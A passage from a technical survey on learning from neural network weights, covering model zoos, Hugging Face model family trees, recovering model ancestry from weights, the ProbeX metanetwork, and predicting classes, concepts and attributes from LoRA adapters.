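A study of stored 3D shapes offers some evidence on that question. It used implicit neural representations, also called neural fields. Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025), in *Weight Space Representation Learning via Neural Field Adaptation*, stored shapes from ten categories, such as aeroplanes, chairs and tables, in three ways. The first was to train a separate small network for each shape, always from the same random weights. The second was to pre-train one base network on many shapes, freeze it, and train a LoRA adapter for each shape. The third also used adapters on the frozen base, but multiplied the base weights by the correction instead of adding it:

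W′ = W ⊙ BA,

where ⊙ means that each entry of W is multiplied by the entry of BA in the same position. All adapters of one kind also started from the same values. The researchers then tried to identify a shape's category from the stored numbers. They used either a linear classifier or the category of the most similar example in the training set.

| What represents a shape | Numbers per shape | Most similar example | Linear classifier |
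|---|---|---|---|
| A whole network, same random start | 30,196 | 50.0% | 78.1% |
| A LoRA adapter on a common base | 29,696 | 75.2% | 86.1% |
| A multiplicative adapter on a common base | 29,696 | 85.1% | 90.0% |

The first row shows that a linear classifier can read content from networks that share only their random starting weights. This suggests that pre-training is not essential, at least for small networks and broad categories. The study did not run this test on networks with different starting weights, so the size of the benefit from sharing them is unknown.

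The common base improved the results further, especially for the comparison with the most similar example, which depends on distances between weight vectors. Pre-training may not explain all of this improvement, because the base network has a different architecture from the separate networks and an adapter can change it only in limited ways. The two kinds of adapter had the same number of weights but gave different results, so the form of the update matters as well as the starting point.

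Yang and colleagues also varied the starting point directly. They fitted each aeroplane twice, first from random values ι₁ and then from a mixture of these with new random values ι₂:

√(1 − λ²) · ι₁ + λ · ι₂.

The two sets of starting weights are identical at λ = 0 and unrelated at λ = 1. For separate networks, the similarity between the two sets of final weights fell roughly linearly as λ grew. For adapters it fell at first and then levelled off, so the frozen base kept the solutions somewhat similar even when the adapters started from quite different values. But averaging the two solutions worked no better for ordinary adapters than for separate networks, which the researchers attribute to the symmetry between the adapter's two factors.

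To break that symmetry, they froze some entries of one factor, at the same positions for every shape. With multiplicative adapters, these entries were set to zero. The two solutions then remained very similar at every λ, and their average still reproduced the shape well, but the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.5%. Making the final weights depend less on the starting weights evidently does not guarantee that they reveal more about the content.

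### Why mixed zoos can still help

The harm from mixing trees seems to conflict with the gains Falk and colleagues got from mixing zoos when they generated weights. In a later study, *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) trained a single autoencoder of the same general kind on 2,000 computer-vision models from Hugging Face. These models have many different architectures and 171 billion weights in total.

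An autoencoder trained on the mixed collection generated ResNet-18s that averaged 40.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without further training. The average was 31.4% when the autoencoder was trained on 2,000 vision transformers, and only 10.7%, about the same as guessing, when it was trained on 360 models of the ResNet family. The quantity of weights explains much of this difference, because the ResNet collection was by far the smallest. Variety had a less consistent effect. On CIFAR-100, the vision transformer collection gave better results than the mixed one, at 32.2% against 26.2%, although it contained fewer weights.

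An autoencoder learns to reconstruct weights, so every weight in every model is a training target, and regularities such as the typical scale of a layer can carry over from one tree to another. A metanetwork that predicts classes, by contrast, has only one set of labels per model and must find a weak signal whose position in the weights depends on the root.

The metanetworks also differ. Horwitz's group uses a linear metanetwork, which applies the same coefficient to the same position in every network, whatever tree the network comes from. Falk's group uses transformer autoencoders with hundreds of millions of parameters, which can treat a stretch of weights differently depending on the weights around it. These autoencoders also receive trained example networks for the target task.

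Finally, the effect of variety depends on which trees the metanetwork will be used on. Horwitz's group measured accuracy on a tree that was already in the training set, where adding models from other trees could easily lower accuracy. A metanetwork intended for unfamiliar trees needs examples of how trees differ, and four trees seem to have been too few in the vision-transformer experiment of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues. Horwitz's mixing experiment also used at most four trees and did not test the metanetwork on a new one, so it cannot show whether training on forty or four hundred would help rather than hurt.

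## Evidence from public model repositories

The number of trees a metanetwork must handle in practice depends on how people make and share models. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, whose records are incomplete and whose models are much less uniform than those in a research zoo.

### How public models divide into trees

Horwitz and colleagues surveyed about 250,000 Hugging Face models whose uploaders had named a base model, to see whether training one expert per tree would be practical. Twenty trees contained half of these models, and the 196 trees with at least 100 models together contained over 70%. The remaining models are in smaller trees, which probably have too few models to train an expert, since even the linear metanetwork in the controlled experiments was trained on 350 models from one tree.

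The survey data are from late September 2024, when the site hosted about 800,000 models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public repositories on 28 February 2026. About 60% of the 2.94 million models in the snapshot used for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* are newer than the survey, with 1.15 million from 2025 and 0.63 million from 2026. The largest trees may therefore have changed since the survey.

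Families of language models tend to be deeper than families of vision models. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) graphed the declared relationships between models and called the result the model atlas. Among more than 314,000 models, over 96% of vision models were one step from the root, compared with 55% of language models. More than 5% of language models were at least five steps away, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports some chains of nearly 40 generations. Merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models, so language model families are often not strictly trees.

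The usual method of fine-tuning also depends on the kind of model. According to the atlas, people almost always fine-tune all the weights of image classifiers, whereas most image generators derived from another model use adapters. Adapters make up only about half of the models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image generator, but most of those derived from the newer Flux and from the language model Llama 3. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, put the number of LoRA adapters on Hugging Face at "hundreds of thousands", which could be from under a tenth to over a third of all repositories. A realistic dataset would thus need mostly fully fine-tuned models for image classifiers and mostly adapters for recent language models and image generators.

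### The bias of declared ancestry

These tree statistics cover only models whose uploaders named a parent. In the 2024 survey, those were about 31% of the models on the site, so the 196 largest trees held only about 22% of all hosted models. The rest could be undeclared members of the same trees, members of smaller trees, or networks that nobody has fine-tuned.

Models with a declared parent are unlikely to be a random sample. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that they almost always have a model card, while models without declared relatives lack one far more often. About 30% of derived models have a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that training software wrote the card. If the software also fills in the parent's name, surveys that rely on declared parents will include too many models made with popular tools.

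Missing links can also make trees look smaller than they are. When the atlas group filled in missing parents by hand in the 800 largest families, it found that some of them were connected. Deleted models cause further gaps. Of the 33,870 models listed as the source of other models, 1,612 are no longer on the site, including a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that 3,038 references still point to.

A model's card, if it has one, may not name the model's immediate parent. For their study of model heritage, Horwitz and colleagues analysed more than 800,000 models and found that 36% had no card, and about 60% had either no card or one without useful information about ancestry. After reading 500 cards by hand, they estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the parent, because many named only the root ancestor. The atlas paper reports that over 60% of models have no card, but this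 figure probably includes uninformative cards, since the 2025 census found only 33% without one.

More recent work still relies on these declarations. *The ATOM Report* (2026) identifies derived models by their base-model tag and leaves out those with five or fewer downloads. These filters are reasonable for measuring adoption, but a metanetwork meant for undocumented models also has to work on the models they remove.

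### Recovering ancestry from weights

Even without a declaration, a model's weights usually reveal its relatives, because fine-tuning changes them only slightly. The method of Horwitz and colleagues has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of models. For full fine-tuning, this is the Euclidean distance between their weight matrices, averaged over layers. For LoRA, it is the largest rank of the difference between corresponding matrices.
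2. Group the models into clusters by distance, one for each tree.
3. Estimate which model in each pair came first from the number of extreme weights.
4. Within each cluster, find the directed tree that connects all the models at the lowest total cost.

In a test tree of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between them. But distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot tell a parent from its child. Step 3 therefore uses kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. For a layer with weights w and mean μ, it is

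E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²,

where E is the average over the layer's weights. Ten weights split evenly between −1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1. If eight are 0 and the other two are −3 and 3, it is 5. The researchers found that kurtosis, summed over layers, rises during general pre-training and falls during specialised fine-tuning. In a family of fine-tuned models, the parent should therefore have the higher value.

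The algorithm scores an arrow from one model to another by their distance, plus a penalty λ if kurtosis suggests the opposite direction. In an invented example, the distances are 1.0 between R and A, 0.8 between A and A1, and 1.3 between R and A1, and kurtosis is highest in R and lowest in A1. With λ = 0.3, the arrows in the chain R → A → A1 total 1.8. The same links total 2.1 with A as the root and 2.4 with A1 as the root. The algorithm chooses the root with the lowest total, R.

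The researchers tested the method on vision transformers they had fine-tuned from five public models. A prediction counted as correct only if both the link and its direction were right.

| Models | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with varying ranks | 105 in five trees | 1.00 |
| LoRA with the same rank | 105 in five trees | 0.96 |
| Full fine-tuning | 105 in five trees | 0.94 |
| A mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning | 105 in five trees | 0.83 or 0.90 (the paper gives both) |
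| A deeper family with five levels | 121 in one tree | 0.79 |

The method also recovered all but one link among five official versions of Stable Diffusion. However, the researchers supplied the number of trees and specified whether each model came from general or specialised training.

Choosing an expert metanetwork requires knowing only which tree a model belongs to, not its exact parent. Clustering assigned every model to the correct tree in the collections of five trees. Horwitz and colleagues, in their work on tree experts, also estimated the number of trees from the distances and again assigned every model correctly. They compared only one layer per model and could cluster up to 10,000 models in under five minutes. The base models in these tests were unrelated, so closely related ones could be harder to separate.

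### Ancestry in a real repository

Real repositories contain many copies, which make it hard to identify a model's parent from distance alone. An unchanged copy of a base model is exactly as far from every descendant as the original is. Quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory, are almost as hard to tell apart from the original.

Horwitz and colleagues added rules for such cases to their atlas method. It treats copies and quantised models as having no children, because 99.41% of quantised models with declared relationships had none. It also assumes that parents are older than their children, which was true of 99.73% of declared pairs. Upload times also help separate two patterns that look similar in the weights. Successive snapshots of one training run form a chain, in which models uploaded close together have similar weights. Models that somebody fine-tunes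 from one parent with different settings are siblings, and their upload order is less closely related to how similar they are.

The group tested this method on three families from Hugging Face. The table gives the percentage of models whose parents each method identified correctly.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the parent with the most known children | 15.0 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
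| Weight distance and kurtosis | 32.8 | 19.3 | 50.5 |
| Atlas method | 78.9 | 80.4 | 85.1 |

The earlier method did much worse here than on the researchers' own models, and on the Llama family it was less accurate than the simplest baseline. Quantised copies seem to be a large part of the problem. The atlas method's accuracy on that family fell from 80.4% to 36.6% without its rule for quantised copies.

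The atlas method uses upload times and the parents that model cards list for merged models as well as weights, so the weights alone do not account for the improvement. The method was scored against declared relationships between models, which may be wrong. To limit downloads, the researchers kept at most three childless models per parent, so the test families were smaller than the real ones.

The atlas also shows that a model's ancestry helps predict its performance. In a family of 17,500 models derived from the language model Mistral-7B, 300 had a known score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Averaging the scores of a model's five nearest labelled relatives in the graph predicted its own score with an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored the graph. The predicted and real scores had a correlation of 0.885. A metanetwork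 could therefore appear to assess public models well just by identifying their relatives. A fair evaluation should compare it with this simple method and keep copies of a training model out of the test set.

### Learning from downloaded models

Training on downloaded models removes the need to build a zoo. Falk and colleagues started with 22,055 Hugging Face models tagged for image classification, segmentation, depth estimation or object detection. They checked whether each model loaded properly and could be cut into tokens, but not how well it worked, and stopped when they had 2,000 for training and 200 for validation. About 42% were transformers and 22% convolutional networks, while 31% had names that did not indicate their architecture. Half seemed to have been trained on versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the rest came with no information about their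 training data.

Falk's group used a modified version of SANE as their autoencoder. SANE cuts layers row by row, and because the layer shapes varied so much, padding would have made up 20% of the data. The group instead flattened each layer into a list before cutting it, which reduced padding to 0.01%. SANE also learns a separate vector for every position in a network, but the largest downloaded model, with 1.3 billion weights, filled 4.5 million tokens. The group therefore computed the position codes from sine waves, which need no learned weights. They scaled the reconstruction error separately for each token, as in their earlier work on mixed zoos.

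The group could not train on copies of models with reordered neurons, because without knowing a model's architecture they could not tell which reorderings preserve its function. The autoencoder therefore had to learn from weights whose neuron order differed between trees.

To test the autoencoder, the researchers generated weights for 25 architectures and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The table shows average accuracy.

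| Source of the starting weights | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.4% | 40.4% |
| Autoencoder trained on a zoo of CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s | 17.4% | 30.7% |
| Large autoencoder trained on downloaded models | 45.6% | 60.5% |

Part of the advantage over random weights may come from the trained example network that the autoencoder receives for each architecture. Before fine-tuning, the generated networks did little better than guessing. Comparing the two autoencoders is more informative and shows that training on a varied collection helps with unfamiliar architectures. The autoencoder trained on downloaded models also produced starting weights that sped up the training of a small language model, although it had been trained only on vision models.

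The large autoencoder trained on downloads generated better ResNet-18s than those trained on a single zoo on four of five image datasets, but the comparison did not include one trained on a mixture of zoos. The large autoencoder also needed more data. When the group trained smaller versions on parts of a collection of downloaded vision transformers, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 33% with 388 million tokens, 5% with 47 million, and 1% (the same as guessing) with 24 million. The group's earlier autoencoder, trained on 200 networks from two zoos, generated more accurate CIFAR-10 networks than the small autoencoder trained on 2,000 downloads. The set-ups differ, but a small, well-chosen zoo may be the better choice when the target architecture is known.

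### Why labels still require controlled models

Falk's group conclude that "curated model zoos are not indispensable". Their results support this for generating weights, which needs no labels. For predicting properties, however, the autoencoder trained on downloaded models did worse than those trained on zoos. The next table gives the R² of a linear model that predicts the test accuracy of ResNet-18s from each autoencoder's codes.

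| Autoencoder trained on | CIFAR-10 networks | CIFAR-100 networks | Tiny ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 zoo | 0.917 | 0.956 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 zoo | 0.927 | 0.962 | 0.957 |
| Downloaded models | 0.694 | 0.916 | 0.903 |

The zoo autoencoders had the advantage of training only on ResNet-18s, and the difference was small on two of the three datasets. But for the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10, R² fell from at least 0.76 to 0.54. The experiment shows that an encoder can learn from downloaded models. It does not show that the predictor built on the encoder can work without controlled models, because the labels for all of these tests came from curated zoos.

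Model cards could supply some labels, but Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of Hugging Face models have a reported accuracy, and these figures are self-reported by uploaders. Researchers can measure a model's accuracy if they know its task and have suitable data, but they usually cannot reconstruct the list of classes or documents it was trained on. Downloaded models are therefore most useful for learning general features of weights and for testing a metanetwork on realistic uploads. Labels about training data have to come mainly from models with training records.

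### What user-made adapters are like

Liu and colleagues collected public LoRA adapters for one model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, which had more of them than any other model at the time. They excluded uploads that lacked licence information, were not in a standard safe file format, or used unusual LoRA features. They also removed broken files, such as adapters whose matrices did not fit the stated base model or contained invalid or abnormally large numbers. The remaining 958 adapters varied in rank and in which of the model's weight matrices they changed. A metanetwork that requires the same matrices from every adapter could not process this collection without a way to handle missing ones.

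Public adapters look much worse when they are found through a name search. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that only six of 80 adapters, randomly sampled from searches for two base-model families, passed its checks. Among those that loaded, 66% belonged to a different base model from the one in the search, and another 18% had weights close to zero. Name searches return many loosely related results, so a mismatch does not mean that the uploader declared the wrong base. But an adapter with near-zero weights barely changes the model, so a label taken from its description would be misleading.

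Liu's group also tested the 958 adapters on 62 tasks, including science questions and text generation. For each adapter and task, they used 100 labelled examples to adjust how strongly the adapter changed each part of the model. The best adapters improved on the base model by more than 5% in relative terms on several tasks, and on many tasks most of the gains were between 1% and 5%. Few did meaningfully better than a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples, and for some tasks no adapter in the collection helped much.

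The group then merged several public adapters with the newly trained one. Choosing the public adapters at random worked about as well as choosing those that performed best on the task or had the most similar weights. Even adapters filled with random numbers gave similar results, so a good score after merging is poor evidence that the public adapters contained relevant knowledge. Knowledge did transfer in a separate collection that the researchers trained themselves, with adapters chosen to suit the tasks. Research collections can therefore contain much clearer differences between adapters than a metanetwork would find among public uploads.

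## Studies of fine-tuned image models

Horwitz and colleagues built their own dataset of large fine-tuned models, Model Jungle (Model-J), to get reliable labels for training data. They also built ProbeX, a metanetwork that can process these models.

### The models in Model-J

Model-J contains 14,000 models in five trees.

| Root | Models | What the group trained | Training data of each model |
|---|---|---|---|
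| Supervised ViT | 1,000 | All weights | 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes |
| DINO | 1,000 | All weights | 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes |
| MAE | 1,000 | All weights | 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes |
| ResNet-101 | 1,000 | All weights | 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes |
| Stable Diffusion, first set (SD200) | 5,000 | LoRA adapters of rank 16 | 5 to 10 photographs from one of 200 ImageNet classes |
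| Stable Diffusion, second set (SD1k) | 5,000 | LoRA adapters of rank 16 | 5 to 10 photographs from one of 1,000 ImageNet classes |

The first three roots are vision transformers with the same architecture but different pre-training. The adapters belong to versions 1.2 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which form a single tree with several levels. SD200 has 25 adapters for each class, and most of its classes are animal breeds. SD1k has five adapters per class.

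The group drew each model's classes and training settings at random, so inferring the settings does not help a metanetwork, whereas it could have been a shortcut in many of the accuracy zoos. The task is hard because each class makes up only 2% of a classifier's fine-tuning data. The models are split into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, which gives a metanetwork about 700 training examples per classifier root.

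### From a linear metanetwork to ProbeX

For one layer with weight matrix X, a linear metanetwork with coefficients W gives label k the score

y_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼₖ Xᵢⱼ.

A linear metanetwork that predicts 100 labels from a 768 × 768 layer has 768 × 768 × 100 = 58,982,400 coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from 700 models. To predict 1,000 ImageNet classes from a single layer of Stable Diffusion, a linear metanetwork typically needs 1.4 billion coefficients, about twice the number of weights in Stable Diffusion itself.

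ProbeX instead describes the layer by its responses to probes. A probe u is a list of 768 numbers, and the response is the product Xu. For example, if X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the probe (1, 0) gives the first column, (1, 3), and the probe (1, 1) gives the sum of both columns, (3, 7). With 768 probes that each pick out one column, and a separate 100 × 768 matrix to turn each response into scores, the result is exactly the linear metanetwork again. This has the same number of coefficients, so probing saves nothing by itself. The savings come from limiting the sizes of the parts:

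1. Learn only 128 probes, u₁ to u₁₂₈.
2. Shorten each response from 768 numbers to 128 with a matrix V that all probes share.
3. Apply ReLU to the shortened responses.
4. Multiply each shortened response by its own small matrix Mₗ and add up the results. This gives a description of the layer with 128 numbers.
5. Multiply the description by a matrix T to get one score per label.

As a formula,

y = T Σₗ Mₗ ReLU(VᵀXuₗ).

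| Part | Size | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 128 × 768 | 98,304 |
| Shared matrix V | 768 × 128 | 98,304 |
| Small matrices Mₗ | 128 × 128 × 128 | 2,097,152 |
| Prediction head T | 100 × 128 | 12,800 |
| Total | | 2,306,560 |

The total is about one twenty-sixth of what the linear metanetwork needs. Without the ReLU, ProbeX would still be a linear function of X, with coefficients

Wᵢⱼₖ = Σₙ Σₘ Σₗ Tₖₙ Mₙₘₗ Vᵢₘ Uⱼₗ,

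where the columns of U are the probes. Mathematicians call this a Tucker decomposition. It computes all 59 million coefficients from 2.3 million numbers, so it cannot represent every linear metanetwork, but it has much less to learn. The ReLU lets ProbeX represent some non-linear functions as well.

ProbeX is not invariant to permutations of neurons, because each entry of a probe corresponds to a fixed position in the layer. This is acceptable within a tree of models fine-tuned from the same ancestor, where neuron order probably changes little. For LoRA models, ProbeX takes the product BA as input, not the separate matrices B and A.

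Training ProbeX on one layer takes less than ten minutes on a small GPU. Horwitz's group trained a separate copy for each layer and kept the one with the best validation score. On the supervised ViT, lengthening the final description helped a lot, while the length of the shortened responses had little effect. Using more than 256 probes reduced accuracy on that model. Deeper versions of ProbeX overfitted.

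### Predicting a classifier's classes

For each of the 100 classes, the metanetwork predicts whether the classifier learned it. Guessing again gives an accuracy of 0.5.

| Root | StatNN | Linear metanetwork | ProbeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.631 | 0.713 | 0.842 |
| DINO | 0.511 | 0.614 | 0.705 |
| MAE | 0.502 | 0.666 | 0.765 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.522 | 0.663 | 0.885 |

StatNN does little better than guessing on the three transformers. Its layer statistics predict accuracy well but contain almost no usable information about which classes a transformer has learned. The linear metanetwork does better using the weights of one layer, and ProbeX does better still on every root. Detailed labels can therefore be predicted even for large networks when the networks share starting weights.

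If ProbeX listed 50 classes for a model fine-tuned from the supervised ViT, about 44 would be right. For a model fine-tuned from DINO, about 35 would be right, compared with 25 by guessing. The same accuracy would be less useful in a repository where few models can recognise a given class. Suppose that 1% of models had learned to recognise bears, and that ProbeX had an error rate of 11.5% both for these models and for the rest. Only about 7% of the models it listed as recognising bears would actually do so.

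The three transformers have the same architecture, but ProbeX's accuracy on them differs by up to 18 points. The most informative layer also differs between MAE and the supervised ViT. Pre-training evidently affects how easily a metanetwork can detect what fine-tuning added, though the experiment does not show why.

This test compared ProbeX with few strong alternatives. The group also tried the graph metanetwork of Kofinas and colleagues on single layers, but had to make it small to fit in 24 GB of memory, and its results were close to random. Hierarchical graph metanetworks, which can process whole transformers of this size, came later.

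### Matching adapters to text

A metanetwork with a fixed list of labels cannot predict a class outside that list, so Horwitz and colleagues trained ProbeX to output a vector for each Stable Diffusion adapter that can be compared with text. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that give an image and a matching caption similar vectors. Training aligns ProbeX's vector for an adapter with CLIP's vector for the name of the adapter's class, and moves it away from those of other classes. To classify a new adapter, one computes CLIP vectors for the candidate class names, which can include classes absent from training, and chooses the name whose vector is closest to ProbeX's output.

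The group excluded all adapters for 30 SD200 classes and 150 SD1k classes from training. The table gives the share of adapters for which the right name came first. The StatNN column shows the better of two versions.

| Set | Classes | Candidates | Chance | StatNN | Linear metanetwork | ProbeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD200 | Known | 170 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.801 | 0.973 |
| SD200 | Unseen | 30 | 0.033 | 0.147 | 0.706 | 0.898 |
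| SD1k | Known | 850 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.382 | 0.296 |
| SD1k | Unseen | 150 | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.343 | 0.505 |

On SD1k, ProbeX scores higher on unseen classes (0.505) than on known ones (0.296), but it chooses among 150 names for the unseen classes and 850 for the known ones. The unseen score is about 76 times chance, while the known score is about 250 times chance. A fair comparison would use the same number of candidates for both. The SD200 score of 0.898 also comes from a small set of candidates, with only 30 names.

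The linear metanetwork beats ProbeX on the known classes of SD1k, which has only three or four training adapters per class. SD200 has about as many training adapters in total, but 17 or 18 per class. Adding classes without adding adapters made the task much harder for both methods.

The known and unseen classes of SD200 come from the same set of 200, so an unseen animal usually has close relatives in the training set. The result shows that ProbeX can recognise new classes of a familiar kind, but it is weaker evidence that ProbeX would work on adapters for other kinds of subject, such as a style of architecture or a particular person.

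The raw weights of two adapters for the same class are often similar. In another test on the 30 unseen classes, the group had some labelled adapters from each class and assigned each new adapter to the class of the closest one. This was correct 83.3% of the time with raw weights and 91.3% with ProbeX's vectors. When the group instead used the average distance to the two closest adapters in each class, accuracy fell to 38.9% with raw weights but rose to 93.3% with ProbeX's vectors.

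In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) match a model's weights to a sample of its training data rather than to text. They train an autoencoder for weights together with a second network that encodes the sample, so that a model's weights and its data get similar codes. Someone with a few images can then search for models trained on similar data, or generate weights for a new model, without describing the images in words.

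### The non-linearity and the choice of layer

On SD200, removing the ReLU from ProbeX lowered its accuracy from 0.973 to 0.953 on known classes and from 0.898 to 0.564 on unseen ones. The full linear metanetwork scored higher on unseen classes (0.706) than ProbeX without the ReLU, so ProbeX's advantage there comes from the non-linearity rather than from having fewer parameters.

Accuracy on known classes poorly predicts accuracy on unseen ones. In their supplement, Horwitz and colleagues list the ten layers that did best on known classes. All ten are in cross-attention, the part of Stable Diffusion that connects the image to the prompt. The table shows four of them.

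| Layer | Known classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Query projection, second-best layer | 0.958 | 0.832 |
| Output projection, fourth-best layer | 0.946 | 0.665 |
| Output projection, sixth-best layer | 0.920 | 0.641 |
| Query projection in the middle of the network, ninth-best layer | 0.866 | 0.848 |

Another query projection was the best layer on both known and unseen classes, so the group's selection rule worked in this case. The table suggests that the rule might not always work, and that a dataset should reserve some classes for choosing the layer as well as for the final test.

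Accuracy on unseen classes also depended on the text encoder. It was 0.860 with OpenCLIP, a separately trained version of CLIP, and 0.564 with BLIP-2, another model of images and text. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to encode prompts, but the OpenCLIP result shows that ProbeX does not need exactly the same encoder.

### A larger collection of adapters

Model-J has at most 25 adapters per class. *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models* (Duszenko and Bielak, 2025) reports a collection of 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, although Hugging Face lists about 91,700 rows for the published version. Each adapter was trained on 4 to 15 ImageNet photographs of one of 264 concepts, such as a breed of dog. The concepts belong to ten categories, including dogs, cats, cars and fruit. All adapters have rank 1 and the same training settings. Producing them took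 2,096 GPU hours, or little more than a minute each.

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the general category, which random guessing would get right 10% of the time. They used three smaller versions of the collection, with nominal sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000. One input they tried was a set of principal components, the directions along which the adapters differ most.

| Input | Numbers per adapter | 1,000 adapters | 10,000 | 50,000 |
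|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 99,648 | 15.6% | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| Principal components | 200 (1,000 for the largest version) | 42.2% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Statistics of each matrix | Up to 896 | 33.2% | 44.2% | 63.7% |
| Statistics of the whole adapter | 7 (5 for the largest version) | 16.2% | 64.8% | 93.2% |

With few adapters, compressing the weights first helps a great deal. With 50,000, the network does best on the full list of weights.

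The last row is hard to believe. It implies that the mean, standard deviation, median, minimum and maximum of all 99,648 weights identify the category as well as the weights themselves, and far better than the same statistics computed for each matrix. The first and last rows also nearly match at all three sizes. A mistake in the experiment, such as passing the full weights to the network in both cases, seems more likely than a real effect.

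The researchers also trained classifiers on one layer at a time, using the smallest version. A classifier trained on one value projection in cross-attention reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 15.6% for all layers together. With only 700 training examples, choosing the right layer evidently mattered more than using all the weights. Most self-attention layers, which do not receive the prompt, gave accuracies close to 10%, though a few reached about 60%.

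### Images or prompts

The classifier's high accuracy on cross-attention layers may partly come from the training prompts. Every adapter in Duszenko and Bielak's collection was trained with the prompt "a photo of sks" followed by its general category, and that category is the label the classifier has to predict.

The mathematics of LoRA shows how a prompt can leave a trace. The value projection in cross-attention receives the encoded prompt, so its input z represents one of the prompt's words. An adapter adds BAz to the layer's output. If g is the gradient of the error with respect to that output, a step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes A by

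ΔA = −η Bᵀg zᵀ.

Each row of this change is a multiple of z, so A moves along the same few directions for all the dog adapters, whichever dogs are in the photographs. Optimisers that rescale each weight separately make this pattern less exact but probably do not remove it. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) uses a related property to analyse adapters. The leading right singular vectors of BA, which are combinations of the rows of A, show which inputs the adapter responds to most strongly.

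A classifier could thus identify the category from the word "dog" in the prompt without learning anything about the photographs. Predicting the breed would be a better test, because the prompt does not contain it. The collection includes breed labels, but Duszenko and Bielak report results only for the ten categories.

The same doubt may apply to matching adapters to text. Model-J's prompts begin with phrases such as "a photo of a", and if the class name came next, ProbeX could partly be recovering that name. The prompt affects how training changes ProbeX's best layer, a query projection, even though this layer receives image features rather than text, because cross-attention compares its queries with keys computed from the prompt.

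Matching weights to text worked less well for image classifiers, which have no prompt. In preliminary experiments, Horwitz's group could match classifiers to the names of known classes but not to those of unseen ones. They suggest that cross-attention makes weights easier to align with text, which is compatible with the prompt explanation. Training adapters with a meaningless placeholder instead of the class name would show how much the photographs contribute. Their contribution matters in practice because people who share adapters often invent their own trigger words.

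Duszenko and Bielak also trained 160 adapters to test whether weights reveal harmful content, half on sexually explicit anime and manga images and half on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A classifier using the weights of the best layer was 98.1% accurate. However, it may only be detecting drawings, because the two groups differ in visual style as well as explicitness. A test with harmless anime images in the second group would show whether the classifier detects explicitness or style.

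### Adapters for faces and styles

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned one image generator more than 60,000 times, each time to insert a particular person's face. They found that the resulting weights lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, which they call weights2weights. A direction in this subspace can correspond to an attribute such as a beard, and moving a fine-tuned model's weights along it changes that attribute in the images the model produces. A random point in the subspace gives the weights of a model that produces a new face.

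The released collection has 64,974 adapters of rank 1, with labels for 40 attributes. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) used part of it to study what an autoencoder offers beyond the raw weights. For each attribute, they fitted one linear direction in the autoencoder's codes and another in the weights. For baldness, which only 2.5% of the adapters have, both directions removed a person's hair smoothly without changing the rest of the face. When the researchers added random noise, the altered codes still produced distorted but recognisable faces, while the altered weights ended up producing only texture.

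The edits worked best for attributes that the linear direction predicted well on held-out adapters, such as sex and eyeglasses. An oval face was harder to predict, and the edit for it barely changed the picture. Simple linear methods can therefore find some visual attributes in adapters that share a root, just as they could find the learned classes in small networks.

Grävinghoff's group report that the 64,974 adapters represent only 9,256 people, with a median of six adapters each, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests. They split their sample of 8,192 adapters at random, so adapters for the same person can be in both the training and the test set. If a person has six adapters in the full collection, a test adapter for that person has about a 37% chance of having at least one of the other five among the 5,734 training adapters. If the whole collection were split in a similar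 way, nearly every such test adapter would have a match in the training set. A predictor could then score well on baldness by recognising the person, so the data should be split by person.

Adapters can also be clustered by artistic style. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) does this accurately from the weights of 3,360 adapters in 140 styles. Like the faces, these styles are visible in the adapters' output.

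### The number of training images

Some properties affect the size of the update. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) predicted how many images an adapter was trained on. They had noticed that adapters trained on fewer images tend to have larger updates, probably because they overfit sooner.

The method describes each layer by the singular values of BA, which measure how strongly the update acts along each of its independent directions. An update of rank 32 has at most 32 nonzero singular values. These values depend only on the product BA, so different pairs of factors with the same product give the same result. For each layer, the method finds the training adapter with the most similar singular values and takes the number of images used to fine-tune that adapter as one vote. It then predicts the number with the most votes.

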